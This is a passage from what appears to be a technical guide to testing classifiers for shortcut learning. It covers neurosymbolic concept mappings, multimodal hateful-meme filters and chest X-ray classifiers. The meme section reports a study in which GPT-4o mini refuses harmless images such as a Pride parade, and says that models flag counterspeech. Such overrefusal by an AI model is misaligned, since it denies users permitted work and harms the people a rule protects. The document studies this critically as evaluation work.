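The surest remedy is to label the concepts. In the hazard-symbol task, fixing the names of *m* symbols leaves (6 − *m*)! one-to-one mappings. Fixing one name leaves 120, and fixing five leaves only the intended mapping, because the sixth follows by elimination. This holds only if the network applies each name to every example of the symbol, which a few labelled images don't guarantee. The labels can also be wrong. In BDD-OIA, many images lack correct annotations for the concepts needed to turn left, and Marconato and colleagues found that labelling didn't prevent collapse for that action.

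A second task helps if its rule treats the concepts differently. Training the package classifier to report whether a package has a skull would fix only the skull's name, leaving 120 of the 720 mappings. Another matching task, such as deciding whether three symbols are all the same, would leave all 720. In the driving example, adding emergency images reduces the 27 mappings to four, none of which would make the classifier overlook a pedestrian. Marconato and colleagues tested this remedy on a few combinations of digits. DeepProbLog had a concept F1 of 0.0% when trained only on sums, 37.6% when trained only on products, and 99.8% when trained on both.

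Adding one fact to the training data can sometimes rule out wrong readings of the concepts. In the MNIST-Half task, the digits run from 0 to 4 and the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These sums allow only the correct reading of 0 and 1, but the network can still get every sum right if it misreads 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2. Adding the sum 0 + 2 = 2 rules out both misreadings. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes an experiment that adds rules to this task in steps, starting with that sum.

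Other remedies try to improve the concepts without labels. Reconstruction makes a second network redraw the image from the concepts, which discourages the first network from giving different objects the same name. An entropy term rewards the network for using all the names equally often. Neither helps with the 720 relabellings, because each relabelling already gives every symbol its own name and uses all the names. Both could still help if one network reads the whole image and gives many different pairs the same names.

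Reading each object separately can prevent shortcuts, but not in every task. Marconato and colleagues trained classifiers on all possible pairs of digits in a task about sums. Between 83% and 100% of accurate runs took a shortcut when the network read both digits together, but none did when the same network read each digit separately. For matching, however, separate reading still leaves 720 mappings from objects to concepts that give the right answers.

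### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, needed only one labelled image per concept for their digit and shape tasks. Their network turns each image *x* into a list of numbers *f*(*x*). For each concept *c*, it averages the lists for the labelled examples to get a prototype *z*. The probability of a concept then falls with the squared distance from its prototype:

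*p*(*c* | *x*) ∝ exp(−‖*f*(*x*) − *z*‖²)

Training on unlabelled images moves each image towards concepts that satisfy the rules, giving more weight to the prototypes the image already resembles. An ordinary network can satisfy the rules on unlabelled images regardless of what the labelled examples look like.

The table gives each system's concept F1 score on MNIST-EvenOdd. The third system, Semantic Loss, penalises the network for outputs that break the rules. "Some concept labels" means that the training data had labels for every 4 and every 9.

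| Remedy | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy term | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Some concept labels | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Entropy term and some concept labels | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All three | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
| Prototypes | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Of the remedies used alone, only prototypes worked for all three systems. The combinations worked about as well as prototypes alone for DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, but not for Semantic Loss.

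Part of the benefit comes from the labels rather than the prototypes. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also trained ordinary networks on the labelled images, with more than 150 altered copies, before training them on the task. DeepProbLog then scored 0.55 on MNIST-EvenOdd, well below its score with prototypes. On Kand-Logic, it reached 0.91 without prototypes and 0.94 with them, so the labels accounted for nearly all of the gain. The method depends on having an example of every concept. The Kand-Logic score fell to 0.65 with one concept unlabelled and to 0.42 with two.

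Results on real driving images were much weaker. With 126 fully labelled images, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 on BDD-OIA from 0.08 to 0.16. The standard deviations were 0.13 and 0.15, so this is weak evidence of improvement. Collapse fell more clearly, from 0.82 to 0.35. Marconato and colleagues had reported a concept F1 of 0.394 for DeepProbLog on the same data without any concept labels, so the two studies probably used different training or scoring.

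Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, made the method easier to apply by picking from a stored list of concept combinations that satisfy the rules, so the designer doesn't have to write a new training objective for each task. Their version identified 96% of digits correctly on MNIST-EvenOdd, compared with 27% for a similar method without prototypes. It roughly matched the older prototype method and took up to 50% less training time per pass. They tested it only on digits and simple shapes, so the poor result on driving images remains unresolved.

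Prototypes probably suit hazard symbols better than street scenes, because all examples of a symbol share a standard design. The labelled examples should still include worn and rotated stickers.

If no labels are available for the concepts, a classifier can at least be uncertain about their names. According to *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026), the ideal is to spread probability evenly over concepts that the data cannot distinguish. For hazard symbols, each name would get a probability of 1/6. But if the network chose names for two identical symbols independently, the names would match only one time in six. A group of networks avoids this problem, because each can use its own consistent names and get the comparison labels right. If the networks disagree about the names, at least some of the names are wrong, but they may also agree because they share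 a mistake.

### Counting shortcuts before training

A designer can check the rules for shortcuts before training a network. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, treat this as a constraint problem whose solutions are all the mappings from actual digits to the network's readings that satisfy the rules. In their small example, a network reads the digits 0 to 3, and training requires only that its readings of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and that its readings of 1 and 2 do too. Eight one-to-one mappings satisfy both sums. Requiring the network to read 1 correctly leaves two of them. Takemura and colleagues say four, which is the correct count if the network may read different digits as the same digit.

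Their program lists the valid mappings and adds rules until only the intended one remains. They prove that this requires, among other things, that swapping two names never turns one valid mapping into another. A matching rule fails this condition for every pair of symbols. Even rules that meet this condition can allow three or more concepts to exchange names in rotation. No known method checks every possible set of rules quickly.

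Takemura and colleagues also group shortcuts by symmetry, treating two solutions as versions of the same failure if a relabelling that preserves the rules turns one into the other. Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, criticises this definition for applying a single relabelling to all concepts, as if they shared one list of values. In practice, colours, shapes and materials have different lists, often of different lengths.

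Xu shows the effect on CLE4EVR, an rsbench task about whether two objects match. The default version has two colours, three shapes and two materials, so the objects can match on all three properties in 12 ways. These 12 solutions make 66 pairs. If the analyst numbers the values of each property and applies the same renumbering to all three properties, symmetry relates only six pairs, and the other 60 (90.91%) look like unexplained failures. If each property has its own renumbering, symmetry relates all 66 pairs and the share of unexplained failures is 0%. Xu doesn't claim that Takemura and colleagues' published counts are wrong, because they don't say in their paper how they combined the properties.

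If each property is relabelled separately, the hazard-symbol argument applied to three properties gives the CLE4EVR rule 2! × 3! × 2! = 24 symmetries. Bortolotti and colleagues state that if training covers all colours and shapes, the only shortcuts in CLE4EVR are those that attribute one object's properties to the other. That seems too optimistic when the label indicates only whether objects match, because consistently renaming the colours would also preserve every label.

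Even the corrected count leaves out some important failures. Xu's symmetries change the values of a single concept, for example from "present" to "absent", but do not swap one concept for another, so they do not cover a model that confuses pedestrians with red lights.

A designer also cannot tell from a count which shortcuts a network will learn. Xu trained classifiers on digit arithmetic and found 94 cases in which the label was right but the digits were wrong. All of them involved a product of zero, where misreading the other digit does not change the result. The rules also allowed systematic confusion at 12 other results, but no network showed it. A designer can use the count to find weak rules, but must still check the concepts that the trained network outputs.

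### Checking the trained classifier

The tester first labels the concepts in a small sample of images not used in training. For packages, ten photographs of each symbol are enough to detect a consistently wrong name. If the network named a symbol correctly at least half the time and the photographs were independent, the chance of ten wrong names in a row would be below 0.1%. Showing that the error rate is below 1% would take about 300 error-free photographs of each symbol, by the rule of three.

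The sample must include images in which concepts that usually occur together appear separately. For the driving example, it needs pedestrians without red lights and red lights without pedestrians, since an image with both can't show whether the model has swapped the two concepts.

The tester then makes a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network gives each name to each true concept. The table is an invented example with 20 photographs of each of three symbols.

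| True symbol | Named "flame" | Named "skull" | Named "oxidiser" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flame | 0 | 19 | 1 |
| Skull | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Oxidiser | 0 | 1 | 19 |

This network distinguishes the symbols but has swapped two names. The operator can exchange the two outputs and repeat the check on new photographs. If flames and skulls had both appeared under "skull", renaming would not help, and the network would need more training. Counts spread across a row suggest that the network recognises that symbol poorly. The matrix should cover the two positions and the two cameras separately, because a name may be right in only some settings.

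If the classifier doesn't name concepts, the tester can train probes to extract them, but a wrong reading may then be the probe's fault.

Finally, the tester applies new rules to the network's names and compares the results with the correct answers. For every pair of concepts, at least one rule should give a different answer when the two are swapped. For six symbols, three rules are enough if each tests whether the left symbol belongs to a given group, and no two symbols belong to exactly the same groups. In the driving example, the emergency rule distinguishes pedestrians from red lights. The tester should include any rule that the operator plans to add later, and repeat all of these checks after retraining, because a new training run may produce a different one of the 720 mappings.

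## Testing a content filter that must combine image and text

A content filter checks whether posts break a platform's rules. Some posts combine a harmless picture with a harmless caption to make an insult, and a filter that judges the two separately has no basis for flagging such a post. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz and colleagues, 2020) gives the mild example of the caption "love the way you smell today", which is a compliment over a picture of roses but an insult over a picture of a skunk.

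This resembles a same-different task because the label depends on how two things fit together. A second caption, "you're so fast", is kind over a cheetah and rude over a snail. Suppose a filter gives each caption and each picture a score, and flags a post when its two scores add up to more than a cut-off. To catch both insults, the smell caption plus the skunk must exceed the cut-off, and so must the speed caption plus the snail, so the four scores must total more than twice the cut-off. Swapping the two pictures makes both posts odd but harmless, so to leave them unflagged, the same four scores must total no more than twice the cut-off. No set of scores can meet both conditions, so the filter has to relate the caption to the picture.

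The task differs from comparing hazard symbols because it also needs world knowledge. A classifier can match two unfamiliar symbols by their appearance, but nothing in a photograph of a skunk shows that skunks smell bad. A filter can therefore fail because it misread the picture, lacked the fact, or didn't connect the fact to the caption. Step-by-step questions like those in Vo and colleagues' decision tree can help separate these causes.

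Some filters must also combine several images, which is even closer to comparing objects. *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together* (2026) describes a data set for this purpose, in which every image must be benign on its own.

### How Hateful Memes was made

Kiela and colleagues at Facebook started with more than a million images from public social media groups in the United States. Removing duplicates and images that weren't memes left 162,000. Annotators then discarded memes that were not in English, broke other rules (such as those on nudity), or contained slurs, which a filter can detect from the text alone. About 46,000 remained. For each of these, the annotators looked for a stock photograph that preserved the meaning and rebuilt the meme with it. This solved a licensing problem and removed traces of particular meme-making tools, which a classifier might have used to predict the label.

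The rule defines hate speech as a direct or indirect attack on people because of characteristics such as race, religion, sex or disability. The skunk post would not count because it is rude to one person and does not attack a group.

For each hateful meme, the annotators then tried to make benign confounders, which are versions made harmless by the smallest possible replacement of the picture or the caption. In the skunk example, they could replace the skunk with roses or change the caption to "skunks have a very particular smell". This step also helped identify memes whose picture or text was hateful on its own. For instance, if no new caption could make a meme harmless, the picture itself was hateful. In nearly all the memes with one part that was hateful on its own, that part was the text.

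Papers use conflicting names for the two kinds of confounder. *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (Lippe, Holla and colleagues, 2020) calls a pair with the same text and different pictures a "text confounder", while Kiela and colleagues call it an "image confounder". "Changed-picture" and "changed-caption" are clearer names.

The main test set has 1,000 memes, divided almost equally between the two labels.

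| Type of meme | Label | Share of test set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful only in combination (multimodal hate) | Hateful | 40 |
| Hateful in one part alone (unimodal hate) | Hateful | 10 |
| Changed-caption confounder | Harmless | 20 |
| Changed-picture confounder | Harmless | 20 |
| Random harmless meme | Harmless | 10 |

In 2020, the two classifiers given only the image were right on about 53% of these memes, and one given only the text was right on 62.8%. Averaging the outputs of an image network and a text network gave 63.2%, hardly better than text alone, which fits the argument about added scores. The best model, a version of Visual BERT that processes words and image regions together, reached 69.5%, compared with 84.7% for trained people.

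### Why text alone beat chance

Kiela and colleagues designed the confounders so that a model would need both the image and the text of a meme, yet the text-only classifier scored almost 13 points above chance. The make-up of the test set explains much of this. A tenth of the memes are hateful in the text or image alone, nearly always the text, and another tenth are random harmless memes with no hateful counterpart. A text-only classifier that got all of these right and guessed on the rest would score 60%.

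A classifier that reads only the caption could also do better than guessing on the changed-caption confounders, because their wording is different. Kiela and colleagues counted the most common words in each type of meme. "White", "black" and "dishwasher" (used in insults to women) are among the top ten in multimodal hate and in the changed-picture confounders, which reuse hateful captions. None of them is in the top ten for the changed-caption confounders, which includes "love", "day" and "world" instead. The annotators who rewrote the captions seem to have removed such words along with the insult.

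Only the changed-picture confounders guarantee errors from a text-only classifier. It must give each one the same answer as its hateful original, so it gets one of the two wrong. If every original is also in the test set, a text-only classifier can score at most 80%. Someone who assumed that the confounders had reduced text-only accuracy to chance might therefore take a score of 75% as evidence that a classifier combines image and text, even though it could have reached that score using text alone.

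The training set encourages the same shortcut. Lippe and colleagues counted 1,750 of its 3,050 hateful memes (57%) as hateful in the image or the text alone, compared with 20% in the test set. Their models did well on changed-caption confounders but struggled with changed-picture ones, which suggests that the models relied too much on the text. The team tried to correct this by showing the models changed-picture pairs three times as often in training. That step alone did not raise the overall AUROC on the development set, which went from 79.8 to 79.6 (on a scale of 0 to 100).

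Other tests of combined content have had similar leaks. *VLSBench* (2024) reports that models trained on text alone did well on several multimodal safety benchmarks, so those benchmarks did not require the image. On a newer meme collection, MemeMind, *From Recognition to Reasoning* (2025) reports 74.1% accuracy for a text-only baseline and 87.4% for the best combined model. The 13-point gap is a better measure of how well the model combines image and text than its overall accuracy.

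### Results from 2025 and 2026

The scores from 2020 are now mainly of historical interest. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report 83.5% on Hateful Memes for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, after training it in three stages. They trained it first to explain memes using background facts from Wikipedia, then to give only a label, and finally to correct its answers on memes for which its predictions were uncertain.

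| Version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy on Hateful Memes (%) |
|---|---|
| No training on memes | 63.4 |
| Trained to explain, then label | 72.0 |
| Trained on labels only | 75.6 |
| Background facts, then labels | 81.9 |
| Labels, then unsure cases | 80.4 |
| All three stages | 83.5 |

Without training on memes, this 2025 model did about as well as the text-only classifier of 2020. The background stage added 3 to 6 points, which suggests that missing knowledge caused some of the errors. Supplying that knowledge may not account for the whole gain, because the training explanations also included the correct label. Training the model to explain first made it less accurate than training it on labels alone (second row), which matters if a filter is expected to justify its decisions.

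On 1,000 memes, a score of 83.5% has a margin of error of about 2.3 points, so it is indistinguishable from the 84.7% that trained people scored. But a high score on Hateful Memes may not carry over to other memes. For *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 base memes covering 25 ways of expressing or opposing hate, and made ten versions of each by changing only the group it mentions. Two-thirds of the 4,500 test memes are hateful. The table shows some of their results, where macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the two labels.

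| Model | Hateful Memes accuracy (%) | FBHM accuracy (%) | FBHM macro-F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "hateful" | 49.0 | 66.7 | 40.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 74.2 | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 70.2 | 56.6 | 52.4 |
| Pixtral 12B | 61.4 | 65.4 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.6 | 54.8 | 46.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, adjusted | 69.8 | 76.1 | 72.8 |

On FBHM, the first four models were less accurate than a baseline that always gives the same answer. Pixtral was more accurate than GPT-5-mini, but its macro-F1 was close to the baseline's, so it probably labelled nearly everything hateful.

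Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the models rely on cues specific to the older data sets. This is plausible for models trained on those data sets, some of which did equally badly, but it is a weaker explanation for the GPT models, which had no such training in this experiment. FBHM also concentrates on difficult cases, so some loss of accuracy is expected. For the result in the last row, Bhaskar and colleagues left the model's parameters unchanged and added learned adjustments to its internal states, using 500 examples made from only 50 base memes. A gain of 21 points from so little data suggests that the model already had much of the necessary information but was applying the wrong standard.

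All the models also flagged counterspeech (posts that object to hate). These posts mention a group alongside hostile words, and the models seem to have responded to those words and not to the post's stance. This may be the most damaging kind of false alarm for the people the rule is supposed to protect.

The GPT models in the table are small, and Xu and colleagues left out closed models because safety filters may block their answers. These results are therefore weak evidence about the largest commercial models of October 2026.

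### Refusals in GPT-4o mini

In *Is GPT-4o mini Blinded by its Own Safety Filters?*, Selvanayagam and Kurti (2025) argue that OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o mini wrongly blocks harmless combinations of image and text because separate filters judge each part before the model can relate them. They sent it 500 memes from the Hateful Memes training set and got 487 usable responses, including 144 refusals.

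For each refusal, Selvanayagam and Kurti sent the image again without the separate text and with a neutral request to analyse it. The model refused 72 of the images again. They attributed these refusals to the image and the other 72 to the text. The refused images included a photograph of Adolf Hitler, but also a Pride parade and a popular picture of Leonardo DiCaprio laughing.

The experiment shows that the model refused some harmless material, but not why. Selvanayagam and Kurti never sent the text alone, so the 72 "text" refusals could include cases where the model refused because of the combination, as a good filter should. The image files in Hateful Memes also have the caption printed on them, so the "image-only" requests probably still contained the words. The second request asked for a description instead of a judgement about hate, which could also have changed the response. Some differences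 may be due to chance, because the researchers sent each image only once more.

Their error counts also appear to include refusals. The table of results is labelled as excluding them, but it adds up to 487 memes, and an appendix says they counted every refusal as "hateful". If so, the model flagged or refused 104 of 362 harmless memes (29%) and missed 12 of 125 hateful ones (10%). Its accuracy was 76%, compared with 74% for always answering "not hateful". The model actually answered "hateful" only 73 times, so at least 31 of the 104 false alarms were refusals. Only 26% of the sample was hateful, compared with 36% of the Hateful Memes training set, so the sample may not have been typical even of that dataset.

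A better version of the experiment would send the picture without its caption, the text alone, and the two together, each several times with the same request. If the model refuses only when the two are together, it is presumably reacting to the combination. If it refuses the picture alone nearly every time, the caption is probably irrelevant.

### A test plan for a current filter

The tester first needs the platform's written rule, including how it treats counterspeech, satire and historical images. Since platforms change their rules, the test should check whether the filter follows the current one. *SingGuard* (2026), a paper from Ant Group about its own filter, describes pairing each example with one rule that applies to it and another that doesn't. When the rule changed in this way, the filter was 74.2% accurate, compared with 64.7% for Qwen3-VL-8B. Its benchmark also includes cases where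 the image and text are harmless separately but unsafe together. A tester should ask for the score on those cases, because an average over many kinds of content can hide it.

The test consists mainly of matched pairs, each with a violating post and a harmless version of it. The tester makes two harmless versions of each violating post, one by changing only the picture and the other by changing only the caption. The tester should report pair accuracy separately for the two types of change, since a filter that ignores the picture may still do well on the changed-caption pairs.

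Using both directions still doesn't fully test the relation between picture and caption. A filter that adds separate scores for each can get the skunk post and its two partners right by giving high scores to the skunk and the original caption. The tester should also swap the pictures of two violating posts, such as the skunk and snail posts, after checking that the new combinations are harmless. A filter that only adds scores cannot get both the original posts and the two new ones right.

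The tester must keep each pair in the same split, and no version of a test meme should appear in the training set. *Unpacking Hateful Memes* (2025) notes that Harm-P, a collection of political memes, contained many duplicates spread across its training, validation and test sets, which made earlier evaluations inaccurate. Each base meme counts as one independent case, so FBHM's test has about 450 independent cases rather than 4,500.

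The report should give misses as a share of violating posts and false alarms as a share of harmless posts. It should list the filter's refusals separately, because their effect depends on how the platform handles them. Refusing a harmless post is a false alarm if the platform then blocks the post, and refusing a violating post is a miss if the platform lets it through. The tester should also break down false alarms by the group a post mentions, and include ordinary harmless posts about each group in the test set.

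Testers then have to apply these rates to a realistic share of violating posts. If we assume that one post in 1,000 is hateful and a filter has the error rates calculated above for GPT-4o mini, only about three in 1,000 flagged posts will be hateful. That share is much higher if the filter sees only posts that users or another program have already reported. Bhaskar and colleagues defend their two-thirds hateful test set by saying they had such review queues in mind.

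Human disagreement limits how much a high score can mean. When Kiela and colleagues' annotators rated the same memes, their Cohen's kappa was 0.68. Kappa is (*p* − *e*)/(1 − *e*), where *p* is the observed agreement and *e* is the agreement expected by chance. With two equally common labels, 0.68 corresponds to agreement on about 84% of memes. Some disagreement may arise because a single label covers different kinds of content. *Beyond Hate* (2026) separates uncivil content from intolerant content, and the skunk post would count only as uncivil.

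The 84.7% accuracy for trained people compares individual annotators with a label settled by several people, and sometimes experts, so a model could exceed it by learning how that group usually decides. But gains beyond about 85% may reflect the annotators' habits more than a better understanding of memes. A practical solution is to have at least five people label every test post and to report accuracy separately for unanimous and divided cases. Errors on unanimous cases clearly come from the filter, but divided cases may need a clearer rule.

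### Whether written confounders resemble real traffic

Harmless confounders, which annotators wrote to be difficult, help test whether a filter can relate a picture to a caption. They don't show how often the filter will fail in use, because few people would post something like a picture of a skunk with the caption "skunks have a very particular smell". Confounders make up 80% of the harmless memes in the Hateful Memes test set, so the false-alarm rate there depends mostly on them. The rate on ordinary posts is probably lower.

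The hateful memes are closer to real traffic because they are reconstructions of memes that people had posted, but the selection changed the mix. The training, development and main test sets together contain 3,800 hateful memes, and exactly half of them have an image or text that is hateful on its own. Since the annotators had already removed every meme with a slur, memes that required combining image and text were probably a minority of the hateful ones in the original groups. A filter that reads only the text might therefore look acceptable on real traffic and still miss nearly all of that minority.

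Confounders chosen to fool one model resemble ordinary posts even less than other confounders do. The competition's final test set had 2,000 memes, including 674 harmless confounders that Visual BERT had misclassified. The set is therefore partly tailored to that model's weaknesses.

*Is AI Ready for Multimodal Hate Speech Detection?* (2026) uses 2,455 memes together with the posts they appeared in. That context may matter when a user shares an offensive meme to criticise it. If a filter will be given the whole post in use, the test should include the whole post too.

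A tester therefore needs a sample of the platform's own posts as well as the matched pairs. If one post in 1,000 is hateful, a random sample would need about 300,000 posts to include 300 hateful ones. The tester can reduce the labelling by sampling separately from the posts that the filter flagged and those it passed. But if people label 3,000 passed posts and find nothing hateful, the rate among passed posts could still, by the rule of three, be as high as one in 1,000. That equals the assumed rate for all posts, so the filter could be missing almost everything hateful. The tester can get a more precise estimate from the same amount of labelling by sampling more heavily from the passed posts that scored just below the filter's cut-off, and weighting each post to account for its chance of being chosen.

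## Testing a medical image classifier

Some medical image classifiers estimate from one scan whether a patient has a disease. Others compare two scans of the same patient to judge whether the disease has changed. The evidence for shortcuts is strongest for single-scan classifiers, but the same hospital and scanner cues can mislead both kinds.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained convolutional networks to detect signs of pneumonia in chest X-rays. Their X-rays came from three American sources with very different disease rates.

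| Source | X-rays | Patients | X-rays with pneumonia (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2 |
| Mount Sinai Hospital | 42,396 | 12,904 | 34.2 |
| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 3,683 | 1.0 |

They trained one network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept all the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the AUROC of each network on new X-rays.

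| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the network trained on both sources did about as well as the network trained on that hospital alone, so the 0.931 doesn't show a large improvement from training on more data.

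A calculation shows where the high pooled score could come from. The pooled test set had 8,388 X-rays from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. At each hospital's overall disease rate, they would divide into X-rays with and without disease as follows.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 2,869 | 5,519 |
| NIH | 266 | 21,796 |

Suppose a rule gives every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH X-ray a low one. Mount Sinai supplies 91.5% of the positives and 20.2% of the negatives, so the rule's AUROC is (1 + 0.915 − 0.202)/2, or about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tested such a rule and got 0.861. Within either hospital, the rule gives every X-ray the same score, so its AUROC is 0.5.

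Now suppose a network also ranks every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one, but ranks the X-rays within each hospital as well as the network trained on both hospitals' X-rays did (AUROCs of 0.805 and 0.733). Its pooled AUROC would be about 0.93. Recognising the hospital and a moderate ability to detect pneumonia could therefore together explain the whole pooled score.

Zech and colleagues set the cut-off so that the network caught at least 95% of pneumonia cases in each test set. The network trained on both sources then had a specificity of 70.6% on the pooled images, but 45.1% at Mount Sinai, 23.4% at NIH and 23.0% in Indiana. A hospital that relied on the pooled figure would expect false alarms for 29% of patients without pneumonia, whereas the rate in Indiana was 77%.

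The pooled test was misleading, but training on both sources may not have made the network worse at diagnosis. It had the highest Indiana score of the three networks, although Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.745 to 0.885.

### How easily a network can identify the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify where each X-ray came from. It correctly identified the source of 99.95% of NIH images, 99.98% of Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right. Cropping out the corner would not solve the problem, because on average 36 of the 49 regions in an NIH image were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty. Image processing and compression may leave traces that reveal the source, as they do in ordinary photographs.

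The researchers tested whether unequal disease rates cause networks to use the hospital to predict pneumonia. They drew five groups, each with 10,000 NIH and 10,000 Mount Sinai patients. Every group had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the researchers divided the cases differently between the hospitals. The third column below shows the AUROC from predicting pneumonia by hospital alone, calculated from the rates.

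| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai (%) | Pneumonia rate, NIH (%) | Hospital alone | Network, pooled test | Network, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1 | 9 | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network's score on the pooled test almost exactly matched its score in Indiana. As the rates became more unequal, its pooled score rose and its Indiana score fell. The confidence intervals for the Indiana scores overlap, so the evidence that the shortcut harmed diagnosis is weaker than the evidence that it inflated the pooled score.

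The problem can also occur within a single hospital. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's inpatient X-rays from its emergency X-rays without error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and their pneumonia rates were 41.1% and 32.8% respectively. The emergency images were also stored with black and white reversed, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through them by hand.

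Some of the difference between hospitals came from labelling. X-rays from Mount Sinai were labelled positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the one used for the other two hospitals. A network that recognises the hospital may therefore be predicting how the images were labelled as well as how ill the patients are.

### Scanners and hidden subgroups

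Adding images from more scanners to the training data can create a new shortcut. In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models*, Sourget, Claßen and colleagues (2026) trained networks to detect pneumothorax (air around the lung that can make it collapse), using 108,076 X-rays from one Spanish hospital with two scanners. They found that training on one scanner's images was associated with a large drop in AUROC, but that adding the other scanner's images led to shortcut learning. Zech and colleagues' experiment suggests including images from both scanners and making the disease equally common in each set.

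Other shortcuts come from treatment. Doctors often treat a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues point out that many NIH X-rays labelled as pneumothorax show one. A network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapse. Patients without tubes are then a hidden subgroup, a group whose poor results don't show in the average because nobody labelled it.

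Suppose 80 of 100 test patients with a pneumothorax have chest tubes, and a classifier detects the condition in 76 of those 80 but only 8 of the other 20. Its sensitivity is 84% overall but 40% for patients without tubes, who most need the diagnosis. In an emergency department, where most patients have not yet been treated, its overall sensitivity would be closer to 40%.

Testing at another hospital would probably miss this fault, because doctors there insert chest tubes too. The tester has to label which images show tubes and report sensitivity on the images without them. The same goes for images from portable scanners, since hospitals use these scanners for patients too ill to travel to the radiology department.

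Shenouda, Flerlage and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of a deep learning model for COVID-19 classification on chest radiographs*, used a design that can reveal some of these differences. They trained and first tested a network on X-rays from 9,860 patients, then assessed it on a more recent set of 5,893 patients, taking account of how each X-ray was made, clinical factors and demographics. This design would not reveal the effects of factors that nobody recorded.

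### Judging change between two scans

Radiologists usually compare a new chest X-ray with an earlier one. *CheXTemporal* (2026) tests whether models can do the same. Each example has two X-rays of one patient and names a finding, such as fluid around the lung. The model must say whether the finding is new, worse, stable, improved or resolved. Seven radiologists labelled 1,787 examples from 197 patients, with one radiologist per case. For a larger set of 282,214 examples, a language model chose the labels by comparing the written reports.

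| Label | Radiologists' set (%) | Report-based set (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable | 36.6 | 51.5 |
| Worse | 24.6 | 23.0 |
| Improved | 23.7 | 13.0 |
| New | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Resolved | 6.4 | 1.1 |

A classifier that always answered "stable" would be right 36.6% of the time on the first set and 51.5% on the second. The best model tested, BioViL-T, scored 27.4% and 26.6%. None of the models had extra training for this task.

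The models are somewhat better than their accuracy figures suggest. BioViL-T's balanced accuracy on the radiologists' set, averaged over the five labels, is 27.8%, compared with 20% for a constant answer. It was right on 58.0% of the "worse" cases but only 10.4% of the "stable" ones. The models chose whichever written description best matched the two images, so the way the "stable" descriptions scored may partly explain the errors, much as a badly placed cut-off would.

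Models also do poorly on longer series of X-rays. *MI-CXR* (Cho, Han and Do, 2026) contains 5,311 multiple-choice questions about series of five X-rays, such as when an abnormality first appeared. Fourteen vision-language models averaged 29.3%, compared with 20% for guessing. GPT-5.2 scored 41.1%, the open model InternVL3.5-38B scored 41.8%, and the four models built for medical use scored between 22% and 30%. Cho and colleagues found that models could often describe a change between two visits plausibly but failed to combine these descriptions into a consistent answer, which suggests a fault in the comparison stage. OpenAI and Google have since announced newer models, so these scores are a poor guide to the best systems of October 2026.

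### What one scan gives away

A classifier can judge some changes from a single scan. In *CheXTemporal*, a finding absent from the later scan must be "resolved", and one absent from the earlier scan must be "new". The table shows how well a classifier would do using some simple rules if it detected each finding perfectly but never compared its severity.

| Rule | Radiologists' set (%) | Report-based set (%) |
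|---|---|---|
| Always "stable" | 36.6 | 51.5 |
| Later scan only: "resolved" if absent, otherwise "stable" | 43.0 | 52.6 |
| Earlier scan only: "new" if absent, otherwise "stable" | 45.2 | 62.9 |
| Both scans: "new", "resolved" or otherwise "stable" | 51.7 | 64.0 |

A future model that scored 60% on the report-based set would beat the constant answer by more than eight points, but it might do so without comparing the scans. To detect this, the tester can report accuracy separately for findings present in both scans.

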